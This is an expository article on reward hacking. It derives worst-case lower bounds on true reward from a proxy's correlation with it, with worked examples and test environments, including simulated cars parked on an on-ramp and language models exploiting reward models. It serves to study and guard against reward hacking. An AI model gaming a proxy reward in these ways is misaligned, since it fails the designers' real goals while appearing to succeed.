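# Worst-case bounds for correlated proxy rewards, and the shift to features nobody measured

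## Proxy rewards and what it means for one to correlate with the true reward

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts in an environment, a formula called the reward function scores each action, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to increase its scores. For most tasks outside games, nobody can write down the right reward function. One for a self-driving car would have to weigh arrival time against passenger comfort and compliance with traffic law, and some of these are hard to measure. Designers therefore train the program on a substitute, called the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the function that expresses what the designer wants, which the training process cannot observe.

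A proxy can keep rising while the true reward falls, which researchers call reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, proposes a definition of reward hacking that starts from correlation. A reasonable proxy is one that rises and falls with the true reward as long as behaviour stays ordinary. The work is interesting largely because this correlation alone gives a lower bound on how much true reward an optimized program gains.

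### Cars that never merge

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated a highway that cars join from an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as possible and brake when the car in front gets close. The trained program sets the acceleration of a few cars and observes only the positions and speeds of those cars and the ones immediately ahead and behind. The designer wants short commutes. The proxy is average speed, which looks sensible because fast traffic and short commutes go together on a road full of human drivers.

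Merging slows traffic because the highway cars have to make room. Pan and colleagues found that small neural networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars slightly, whereas larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp and leave them there. Highway traffic then runs freely, and because the highway cars greatly outnumber the ramp cars, the average speed goes up even though it includes some cars at zero. Suppose there are twenty cars on the highway and two on the ramp. If the two merge and everyone drives at 20 metres per second, the average is 20. If the two stand still and the other twenty speed up to 25, the average is about 22.7. But the people on the ramp never arrive, so their commute time and that of anyone queuing behind them grow for as long as the simulation runs.

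### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

At each time step, the environment is in some *state* $s$ (where the cars are and how fast they move) and the program picks an *action* $a$ (how hard to accelerate). The environment then moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the process repeats. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives each *state-action pair* a number. The program picks actions according to a *policy* $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in every state.

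The *return* of a policy is its total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much less: a reward $t$ steps in the future counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. In the form that Laidlaw and colleagues use, the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$ is

$$J(\pi,R) = (1-\gamma)\left(\bar R_0+\gamma\,\bar R_1+\gamma^2\,\bar R_2+\cdots\right),$$

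where $\bar R_t$ is the reward that the policy earns at step $t$, averaged over everything that might happen when it runs. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights on the time steps add up to one, so a return has the same scale as a single reward.

One can add up the same sum in another order. Instead of going through the time steps, go through the state-action pairs and ask how much discounted time the policy spends in each. That share is the *occupancy measure*:

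$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

The shares add up to one, and the return becomes an average of rewards weighted by them:

$$J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

For example, suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and a policy starts in a state-action pair with reward 4, then stays forever in a pair with reward 2. The first pair has occupancy 0.1 and the second 0.9, so the return is $0.1\times4+0.9\times2=2.2$. The discounted sum of rewards, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is also 2.2.

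Writing returns this way shows that training changes only the weights, while the rewards attached to the pairs stay fixed. It also shows that the reward at a pair with zero occupancy has no effect on a policy's return, whatever its size.

### Two definitions that were too narrow

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition of reward hacking that excludes functions that were never proxies. Training on the negative of the true reward, for example, will lower the true reward, but nobody would call that hacking. They also wanted the definition to specify how bad the outcome must be to count as hacking. A language model that gives mediocre answers after training has arguably not hacked its reward, while one that produces gibberish has.

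Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) made the best-known earlier attempt, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. An unhackable proxy would be safe to optimize by any method, since a higher proxy return could never mean a lower true return. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores better by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, although this is worth less to the owner. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal occurs.

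The second proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or does not. If the robot can choose at random whether to clean, the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy but a true reward of 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that two unhackable reward functions always rank all policies identically, provided neither gives every policy the same return. Suppose we mix a policy that is best under both functions with one that is worst under both, by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each run to choose between them. As the weight shifts from the worst policy to the best, both returns rise steadily from minimum to maximum. Any other policy therefore matches one mixture in true return and one in proxy return. If these were different mixtures,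 a mixture halfway between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, which unhackability forbids. They must therefore be the same mixture, so both functions rank the policies in the same order. A longer proof covers policies that cannot toss a coin at the start and remember the result. The result still holds if we consider only policies that come close to maximizing the proxy.

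Non-trivial unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this result and corrects its condition to require that the policies' occupancy measures not all lie on one line. (Along a line, a return can only rise, fall or stay constant, so a proxy cannot agree only partly with the true reward.) But reinforcement learning normally searches a continuous range of policies, where a non-trivial unhackable proxy must rank policies exactly as the true reward does, and a designer who already had that ranking would not need a proxy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it also counts policies that training would never find. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable merely because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty.

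The other definition that Laidlaw and colleagues rejected comes from work on robust decision-making. It requires the proxy to differ from the true reward by at most some constant $c$ in every state and for every action. No reasonable $c$ covers the stopped cars on the ramp, because their commute times grow without end while the average speed stays normal.

### A correlation over visited behaviour

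Designers, Laidlaw and colleagues argue, usually have some typical behaviour in mind when they pick a proxy, and they pick one that tracks their goal under that behaviour. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stands for this ordinary behaviour. (Laidlaw and colleagues call it the base policy.) A proxy $\tilde R$ is *r-correlated* with the true reward $R$ if, for some $r$ above zero,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r.$$

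This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over state-action pairs, weighted by the reference policy's occupancy measure. The two returns are the means of the two rewards under that weighting, and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the rewards' standard deviations.

The definition covers reward functions learned from data as well as hand-written ones. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a learned reward's mean squared error from the true reward is at most $\epsilon\sigma_R^2$ on the reference policy's behaviour, the correlation $r$ is at least $1-\epsilon$. An error of a tenth of the variance gives a correlation of at least 0.9.

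Weighting by the reference policy makes the definition realistic, but it also means that the correlation puts no limit on how far the two rewards differ at pairs the policy never visits. At rarely visited pairs, the limit is loose. The standardized true reward has variance one, so at a pair that takes up a share $\epsilon$ of the reference policy's time, it can lie up to about $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ standard deviations from the mean. For a share of one in ten thousand, that is 100 standard deviations. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that intensive optimization may exploit the unvisited regions. In the traffic case, human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so a correlation computed from human driving carries almost no information about cars that do.

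So $r$ depends on the reference policy as well as on the two rewards. Pan and colleagues also computed correlations, each over 30 simulated runs of a policy, once early in training and once at the peak of its proxy reward. In most settings the correlation was positive, somewhat lower for the trained policy but still high, and hacking occurred anyway. For speed and commute time in merging traffic, however, it was negative. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation for the same two quantities, using an imitation of human driving as the reference policy. The two results are compatible because they rest on different behaviour, and because Pan and colleagues compared whole runs while Laidlaw and colleagues compared single moments. But a designer who estimates $r$ from one policy's data should not expect the estimate to hold for another policy.

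### The reference policy as threshold

The reference policy also supplies the line that the definition needs. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimized for an r-correlated proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does:

$$J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R).$$

The proxy is hackable if some policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. A designer who ends up with such a policy would have done better to skip the training and keep the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

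Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that the reference policy can be chosen freely. If the reference is very good, a trained policy can fall short of it and still do more good than harm. They add that a single threshold gives no scale, so a policy barely worse than the reference counts the same as a disastrous one. Both points are correct, but they do not affect the mathematics, which concerns the size of the gap in true reward and works for any reference policy. They do limit the label "reward hacking", which means only that a policy is worse than the chosen reference, and how bad that is depends on the reference.

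### The five test environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. In each, they chose a reference policy, found that the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated under it, and then trained on the proxy without restraint. The trained policy earned less true reward than the reference policy in every environment. To measure true reward, the researchers used a stand-in that they withheld from training.

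| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merging | Average speed of all cars | Short average commute time | Imitation of a human-driving model |
| Pandemic control | Infections and severity of restrictions | The same, plus political cost | Imitation of hand-written and real government strategies |
| Glucose control | Low cost to the patient | Low health risk | Imitation of a conventional insulin controller |
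| Tomato watering | Watered tomatoes, plus a bonus at a sprinkler | Watered tomatoes | Policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions |
| Language model | Score from a small reward model | Score from a large reward model | The model before reward training |

In the pandemic simulator, the policy raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions after seeing each day's test results. The proxy reward omits political cost. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, political cost has a weight of 10 in the true reward, the same as infections, while the restriction level has a weight of 0.1. Pan and colleagues found that their larger networks imposed restrictions early, before the public could see signs of an outbreak. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it incurred the political cost that the proxy left out.

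The glucose simulator models patients with type 1 diabetes, and the policy gives them insulin. Which reward is "true" depends on whose wishes the designer is trying to serve. Pan and colleagues originally used health risk as the proxy and cost as the true reward, because a poorer patient may prefer the cheapest treatment to the safest. Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two.

Tomato watering is a toy problem on a small grid. A sprinkler is at the end of a narrow hallway, and a robot standing there sees every tomato as watered, so it collects a high proxy reward without watering any.

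The language-model case imitates reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a chatbot on a reward model fitted to people's preferences. The proxy is a small reward model with 70 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the true reward is a larger one with 8 billion, which is itself only a better proxy. In the other four environments, Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a policy directly on the true reward to see how high a score was possible. They did not do this for the language model because they found that enough optimization could hack the large reward model too.

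## How a correlation gives a lower bound on the true reward

Training changes only the weights in a return, so the true reward that a policy gains depends on how well the new weights align with the true reward. The designer can't measure that alignment, but can measure how well the new weights align with the proxy, and knows how the proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy. Together, these two facts limit how badly the new weights can align with the true reward, which gives a lower bound on the true reward gained.

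### The gain as an average over the reference policy's behaviour

The derivation uses the standardized proxy $\tilde Z$ and the standardized true reward $Z$, which already appeared in the definition of $r$:

$$\tilde Z=\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}},\qquad Z=\frac{R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}.$$

Under the reference policy, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and the average of their product is $r$. The quantity of interest is the gain

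$$G=\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[Z],$$

the trained policy's improvement in true reward over the reference policy, counted in standard deviations. A negative $G$ is reward hacking.

The difficulty is that $G$ averages over the trained policy's behaviour, while $r$ describes the reference policy's. The *density ratio* connects the two:

$$L(s,a)=\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)}.$$

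A ratio of 3 means that the trained policy spends three times as large a share of its time in that state-action pair as the reference policy does. To average any function over the trained policy's behaviour, one can average it over the reference policy's behaviour with $L$ as an extra weight, so $G=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}[L\,Z]$. And because $Z$ averages zero under the reference policy, subtracting 1 from $L$ changes nothing:

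$$G=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\big[(L-1)\,Z\big].$$

The factor $L-1$ measures the change in behaviour. It is positive where the trained policy goes more often than the reference policy and negative where it goes less often. Its average is zero. The same step gives the trained policy's mean standardized proxy reward, $p=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}[(L-1)\tilde Z]$, which the designer can measure.

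One more quantity measures how far the policy has moved overall. The *chi-squared divergence* is the variance of the density ratio under the reference policy,

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\big[(L-1)^2\big].$$

It is zero for the reference policy itself and grows quickly when a policy seeks out things that the reference policy seldom does.

The rest of the derivation uses a small example. An outcome has two features, $m$ and $u$, each either $+1$ or $-1$, and all four combinations are equally likely under the reference policy. The proxy is $m$. The true reward is $0.8m+0.6u$, which has variance $0.64+0.36=1$ and a correlation of 0.8 with the proxy. Training produces a policy with the probabilities below.

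| Outcome $(m,u)$ | Reference policy | Trained policy | $L-1$ | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(+,+)$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |
| $(+,-)$ | 0.25 | 0.65 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| $(-,+)$ | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.8 | −1 | −0.2 |
| $(-,-)$ | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.8 | −1 | −1.4 |

The policy gets $m=+1$ nine times in ten, so $p=0.9-0.1=0.8$. The divergence is the average of the squared entries under $L-1$, which is $0.25\times(0+2.56+0.64+0.64)=0.96$. The true reward, computed from the last column, rises from 0 to 0.40, but the designer can't see that column and knows only $p$, $\chi^2$ and $r$.

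### The part along the proxy and the part that is left over

Both factors in the formula for $G$ have something to do with the proxy, and we can separate that part from the rest. For the true reward, write

$$Z=r\,\tilde Z+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;U.$$

This is what a statistician would call a regression of the true reward on the proxy. The leftover $U$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and it has no correlation with the proxy under the reference policy. In geometric language, it is at right angles to the proxy. The change in behaviour splits in the same way:

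$$L-1=p\,\tilde Z+W,$$

where $W$ also has mean 0 and no correlation with the proxy. Since the two parts are at right angles, their variances add up to the variance of the whole, as in Pythagoras's theorem. The variance of $W$ is therefore $\chi^2-p^2$.

Now multiply the two expressions and average over the reference policy's behaviour. The cross terms vanish because $U$ and $W$ have no correlation with $\tilde Z$, which leaves

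$$G=r\,p+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}[W\,U].$$

The first term is the gain that the proxy accounts for. The second is the effect of everything else the policy changed on everything else the true reward contains. The designer has no way of measuring $\mathbb{E}[WU]$, because $U$ is the part of the true reward that the proxy misses. But its size has a limit. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is never larger in size than the product of the two root-mean-squares, which here are $\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}$ and 1. In the worst case the average is $-\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}$, and so

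$$G\;\ge\; r\,p-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}.$$

This is Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues, and its right-hand side is the *guaranteed gain*.

In the example, the guaranteed gain is $0.8\times0.8-0.6\times\sqrt{0.96-0.64}=0.64-0.339=0.301$, and the actual gain is 0.40. The leftover part of the true reward is $u$, and the trained policy lowered the average of $u$ from 0 to −0.4. This reduced the 0.64 that the proxy accounts for by $0.6\times0.4=0.24$, leaving the actual gain of 0.40. The bound allows for a loss of up to 0.339 because the designer doesn't know what the leftover part is, and the same policy could have lowered a different one by more.

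Liu and colleagues derive the formula by a longer argument that also shows it is exact. They look for the reward function under which the given policy earns least, among all those that have a fixed mean and variance and correlation $r$ with the proxy. Fixing the variance makes this set the surface of a sphere, which is not convex, so the usual theorems of optimization do not apply directly. But a policy's return is a linear function of the reward, and a linear function on a sphere has only two stationary points, its minimum and its maximum. Their equations give the minimum. This worst-case reward gives the policy exactly the guaranteed gain, so nobody can derive a higher bound without knowing more about the true reward than its correlation with the proxy.

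### The earlier bound

Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues uses the same ingredients:

$$G\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(p-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

In the example this gives $(0.8-0.6\times0.980)/0.8=0.265$, somewhat less than 0.301.

The proof subtracts from the proxy the part that the true reward explains. The difference, $\tilde Z-rZ$, has variance $1-r^2$ under the reference policy and mean $p-rG$ under the trained policy. By Cauchy-Schwarz, this mean is at most $\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$, the product of the root-mean-squares of the difference and of $L-1$ under the reference policy. Solving for $G$ gives the lower bound.

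The Cauchy-Schwarz step in this argument is loose whenever the gain $G$ is not zero. It holds with equality only if the whole change in behaviour points along the difference $\tilde Z-rZ$. That difference is at right angles to the true reward, so the change would be too, and the gain would be zero. When the gain is not zero, part of the change points along the true reward or against it, and only the remainder, of variance $\chi^2-G^2$, can point along the difference. Replacing $\chi^2$ with $\chi^2-G^2$ and solving for $G$ again gives the bound of Liu and colleagues.

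For any fixed policy, the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues rises with $r$, as differentiating it shows, even though the factor $1/r$ seems to imply that a worse proxy guarantees more true reward. They raise this issue themselves and show that their bound can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times $(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$, which is approximately $r/2$ when $r$ is small. The corresponding ceiling on the newer bound is $r\sqrt{\chi^2}$. With $r=0.8$, the two ceilings are 0.5 and 0.8 times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the newer bound guarantees 60% more for a policy whose change of behaviour is all along the proxy.

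### The bound as a sum of two angles

The formulas are easier to remember as geometry. We can picture each function of the state-action pairs as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation under the reference policy. The correlation between two functions is then the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The three relevant arrows are the change in behaviour $L-1$, with length $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and the proxy and true rewards, each with length 1.

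Let $\alpha$ be the angle between the change in behaviour and the proxy, and $\beta$ the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Then

$$\cos\alpha=\frac{p}{\sqrt{\chi^2}},\qquad \cos\beta=r,$$

and the gain is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the cosine of the third angle, the one between the change in behaviour and the true reward. The designer knows two sides of a triangle on a sphere and wants to know how long the third can be. It is longest when the arrows fan out in one plane with the proxy in the middle, and then the two angles simply add up. The guaranteed gain is therefore

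$$\sqrt{\chi^2}\,\cos(\alpha+\beta),$$

and expanding the cosine of the sum gives back the formula of Liu and colleagues term by term.

In the example, the change in behaviour is 35.3° from the proxy, and the proxy is 36.9° from the true reward. At worst the change is 72.1° from the true reward, which gives a lower bound of $0.980\times\cos 72.1°=0.301$ on the true reward. The actual angle is 65.9°.

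The same reasoning applies outside reinforcement learning. *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (Cook, 2019) gives the general rule for three arrows, which is the law of cosines on a sphere. If two of the angles between the arrows are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the cosine of the third is $\cos\alpha\cos\beta+\sin\alpha\sin\beta\cos\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the angle at which the two known sides meet on the sphere. The worst case is $\gamma=180°$. In the four-outcome example $\gamma$ is 135°, because the policy lowered $u$ only in cases where $m$ was $+1$ and so did not move solely against $u$.

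The same inequality shows that if $X$ correlates positively with $Y$, and $Y$ with $Z$, then $X$ is guaranteed to correlate positively with $Z$ only when the first two correlations are strong. A post on the forum LessWrong, *when is correlation transitive*, proves this with the same split and use of Cauchy-Schwarz, and finds that two equal correlations must exceed about 0.71 to guarantee a positive third. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, looked for the ranges of two correlations that guarantee a given level of the third, with variables from different studies in mind. A designer with a proxy is in a similar position, because no data set contains the trained policy's behaviour together with its true reward. The correlation between proxy and true reward comes from one set of behaviour, and the trained policy's effect on the proxy comes from another.

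The LessWrong post also has a much more favorable average-case result. If the three arrows point in random directions apart from the two known correlations, the expected third correlation is the product of those two. The expected gain is therefore $rp$, or 0.64 in the example, because the leftover term averages out to zero. This result assumes that what the policy does with its remaining freedom is unrelated to what else the designer wants. In the example they are related, since the policy raised $m$ by lowering $u$, and the gain was 0.40.

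The angles also settle how the two bounds compare. Subtracting the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues from that of Liu and colleagues and simplifying leaves

$$\sqrt{\chi^2}\,\tan\beta\,\big(1-\sin(\alpha+\beta)\big).$$

A sine is never more than 1, so this difference is never negative, and the newer bound is never lower. For an imperfect proxy and a policy that has moved at all, the difference is zero only when $\alpha+\beta$ is exactly 90°. Both bounds equal zero there, so they change sign together. Either bound therefore gives a designer the same answer about whether a policy is certain to beat the reference policy. The newer bound is useful when the designer also cares about the size of the guarantee.

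### When the guarantee is positive

The guaranteed gain is positive when $\alpha+\beta$ is below 90°. In terms of the measured quantities, $p$ must be positive and

$$p^2>(1-r^2)\,\chi^2.$$

The ratio $p^2/\chi^2$ is the share of the policy's change in behaviour that lies along the proxy, and $1-r^2$ is the share of the true reward's variance that the proxy does not explain. For the guarantee to hold, the first share must exceed the second. In the example the shares are 67% and 36%, so the guarantee holds. For this policy, it would hold for any correlation above 0.58.

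| Correlation $r$ | Share of the change that must lie along the proxy | Largest angle between change and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 17° |
| 0.5 | 75% | 30° |
| 0.7 | 51% | 44° |
| 0.9 | 19% | 64° |
| 0.99 | 2% | 82° |

These numbers are hard to meet when the proxy is weak. With a correlation of 0.3, nearly everything the trained policy does differently must show up in the proxy.

The condition also penalizes changes that do no harm. Suppose the example has a third feature, independent of the other two, that is $+1$ half the time under the reference policy and 95% of the time under the trained one. Neither the proxy nor the true reward depends on it, so $p$ is still 0.8 and the gain is still 0.40. But the divergence rises from 0.96 to 2.55, the share along the proxy falls to 25%, and the guaranteed gain falls to −0.19. The designer cannot tell whether such a change is harmful, because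 that depends on the part of the true reward that the proxy misses, so the bound has to treat every unexplained change as a possible loss.

Training less, so that the policy stays closer to the reference, does not make a negative lower bound positive if the policy merely moves less far in the same direction. Suppose we flip a fair coin at the start of each run to choose between the trained policy and the reference policy. This halves $L-1$ everywhere, and with it $p$, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, the gain and both bounds. A lower bound of −0.4 becomes −0.2, which is still negative. To make the bound positive, the policy has to change direction by giving up the changes in behaviour that add little proxy reward for how far they move it from the reference.

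### The correlation has to be right

The bound is a theorem, so it can fail only if one of its assumptions, such as the value of $r$, is wrong. If the designer in the four-outcome example assumed a correlation of 0.8 but the true correlation were 0.5, the correct guarantee for the same policy would be −0.09 instead of 0.30.

Underestimating the correlation $r$ is safer than overestimating it. Liu and colleagues point out that, for a fixed policy with a positive mean proxy reward, the guaranteed gain rises with $r$. A designer who is sure only that the correlation is at least 0.7 can therefore use 0.7 and get a valid guarantee of 0.16. This doesn't hold if the mean proxy reward is negative, but in that case the bound doesn't guarantee a gain anyway.

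A designer can estimate the correlation $r$ by obtaining the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, for instance by asking experts to score it. Liu and colleagues suggest putting a confidence interval around the estimate with a standard method, Fisher's z-transformation, and using the lower end. If 50 independent scored examples show a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.88, and using the lower end cuts the guarantee in the example from 0.30 to 0.12. Successive moments of one run resemble each other, so they narrow the interval less than the same number of independent examples would. Liu and colleagues concede that without any such scores, neither their method nor the one by Laidlaw and colleagues has a principled way of choosing $r$.

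The guaranteed gain is in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference policy, and a designer who cannot observe the true reward may not know how large a standard deviation is. A guarantee of 0.3 could mean three minutes off the average commute or three seconds. The sign of the guarantee does not depend on the unit, which is another reason why the condition for a positive guarantee is the most useful part of the result.

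The guarantee also compares the trained policy only with the reference policy, not with the best possible one. Laidlaw and colleagues add a corollary for designers who start from a good policy. If the reference policy falls short of the optimum by at most $\epsilon$ standard deviations, the trained policy falls short by at most $\epsilon$ minus the guaranteed gain.

### The density ratio has to be exact

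The bound uses the true divergence, which one can compute by counting in a small problem like the four-outcome example. In large environments, both groups of researchers estimate the density ratio with a neural network, and an error in that estimate makes the computed bound inaccurate.

An estimate of $\chi^2$ is dangerous when it is too low, because it makes the policy look closer to the reference than it is. If the designer in the example estimated $\chi^2$ as 0.70 instead of 0.96, the formula would return 0.49, which is more than the policy really gains. The designer can rule out any estimate below $p^2$, because a variance cannot be negative and so the divergence is never smaller than $p^2$. An estimate of 0.70 passes this check because $p^2$ is 0.64 here.

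### One unvisited outcome removes the guarantee

Both theorems require the trained policy to visit only state-action pairs that the reference policy also visits. This condition prevents division by zero in the density ratio, but it is not purely technical.

Suppose the example has a fifth outcome that never occurs under the reference policy and has a proxy reward of 0. The trained policy reaches it 1% of the time, with that probability taken from $(+,-)$. If the true reward there is $x$, the gain is $0.398+0.01x$. The correlation does not constrain rewards at outcomes the reference policy never reaches, so $x$ can be any number and the gain has no lower bound. The gain is −0.60 when $x=-100$ and −9.6 when $x=-1000$. Making the outcome rarer does not help, because a more negative $x$ can produce the same loss.

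When the reference policy does visit the fifth outcome, but seldom, the guarantee fades gradually. The table keeps the trained policy's visits at 1%.

| How often the reference policy reaches the fifth outcome | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|
| Once in a thousand | 0.26 |
| Once in ten thousand | −0.05 |
| Once in a million | −5.4 |

So the assumption can hold without making the bound useful. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, and a reference policy that occasionally takes random actions will eventually do almost anything. Both satisfy the assumption. But if the trained policy often does something that the reference policy does once in a million times, the bound allows for a very large loss. This happens with the stopped cars on the ramp, where the density ratio is enormous at exactly the state-action pairs for which average speed is a poor proxy for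 commute time.

### Improvement is not always possible to guarantee

The bound is zero for the reference policy itself. So if the assumptions hold, a designer who picks the policy with the highest guaranteed gain, and keeps the reference policy when no guarantee is above zero, will never end up worse off. No policy has a guarantee above zero if the reference policy already earns the maximum proxy reward, or if the only way to improve is to visit something new. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a stronger negative result, which their main text calls Theorem A.3. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which some policy beats the reference policy on both the proxy and the true reward without visiting anything new, yet no policy has a positive guarantee.

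The construction is simple when the correlation is 0.5. Each run lasts one step. With probability 2/3, the program can choose between actions $a$ and $b$, and the reference policy picks each half the time. Otherwise there is no choice, and the outcome is $c$. All three outcomes are therefore equally likely under the reference policy.

| Outcome | Proxy | True reward | A rival true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
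| $a$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $b$ | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| $c$ | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Always choosing $a$ raises the proxy by 0.41 standard deviations and the true reward by 0.82, and no policy does better on either. But the newer bound guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.41, and the earlier bound only that it falls by no more than 0.60. The change in behaviour is at 60° to the proxy, and the proxy is at 60° to the true reward. Those two angles allow the change to be anywhere from 0° to 120° from the true reward, and here it is at 0°.

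The last column shows that this caution is justified. The rival reward also has a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy, so the designer cannot rule it out. If it were the true reward, always choosing $a$ would lose 0.41 standard deviations, exactly the loss that the newer bound allows, and the program should choose $b$ instead. Any departure from the coin toss helps under one of the two rewards and hurts under the other. A better inequality would not change this, because the correlation alone cannot show which reward is the true one.

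Laidlaw and colleagues also state a positive result. For every correlation above zero, there is an environment where some policy has a positive guarantee and where maximizing the bound leads to the best policy for the true reward. The environment they construct to prove this gets the divergence wrong by a factor of two, and it works only for correlations above 0.5. The claim is still correct, as a variant of the four-outcome example shows. Suppose the program chooses $m$, a coin toss decides $u$, and the true reward is $rm+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,u$. Always choosing $m=+1$ makes $L-1$ equal to the proxy, so $p$ and $\chi^2$ are both 1. The newer bound is then $r$, which is also the actual gain, and the earlier bound is about half that for a weak proxy.

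The two environments differ in whether the program can affect the part of the true reward that the proxy misses. In the coin-toss environment it cannot, so its behaviour changes the true reward only through the part the proxy captures. In the three-outcome environment, the only available choice affects both parts at once. Laidlaw and colleagues found no general condition that designers can use to determine in advance which kind of environment they have, and they advise computing the bound for the trained policy and checking whether it is above zero.

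## Why the worst-case reward is not the true reward

The reward functions that have correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy make up the *correlation set*. A policy's *worst-case reward* is the function in this set under which the policy does worst, and the guaranteed gain is what the policy earns under it. Liu and colleagues train policies against this reward. Its only information about the designer is the proxy and $r$, and everything else in it comes from the policy, so it is not a cautious estimate of what the designer wants.

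### The formula

The change in behaviour, $L-1$, splits into a part along the proxy and a leftover part $W=L-1-p\tilde Z$. In standardized form, the worst-case reward is

$$R^*=r\,\tilde Z-\frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}}{\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}}\;W.$$

It starts from $r$ times the proxy and subtracts a multiple of whatever the policy does more often than the proxy explains.

No candidate is worse, which we can show by splitting each reward function into a constant, a multiple of the proxy, and a remainder uncorrelated with the proxy. Standardizing makes the constant zero, and the correlation fixes the multiple at $r$. The total variance is 1, so the remainder has variance $1-r^2$, but it can point in any direction at right angles to the proxy. The candidates therefore form a sphere of radius $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The policy's return under a candidate is $rp$ plus the average product of the remainder and $W$. That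 product is linear in the remainder, so the return is lowest when the remainder points directly away from $W$ and highest when it points along $W$. Changing the minus sign in the formula to a plus gives the best case.

In the four-outcome example, with $r=0.8$, the worst-case reward of the trained policy looks like this:

| Outcome $(m,u)$ | Trained policy | $W$ | Worst-case reward | True reward |
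|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(+,+)$ | 0.25 | −0.8 | 1.65 | 1.4 |
| $(+,-)$ | 0.65 | 0.8 | −0.05 | 0.2 |
| $(-,+)$ | 0.05 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.2 |
| $(-,-)$ | 0.05 | 0 | −0.80 | −1.4 |

Averaged over the trained policy's behaviour, the worst-case reward is 0.30, which is the guaranteed gain, and the true reward is 0.40. Both have a correlation of 0.8 with the proxy, but they differ in how they depend on $u$. The true reward is always 1.2 higher for $u=+1$ than for $u=-1$. The worst-case reward is 1.70 higher for $u=+1$ when $m=+1$ and the same for both when $m=-1$, because the policy shifted the balance of $u$ only where $m=+1$. The worst-case formula would give the same values whatever the designer thought about $u$.

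### A reward that changes with the policy

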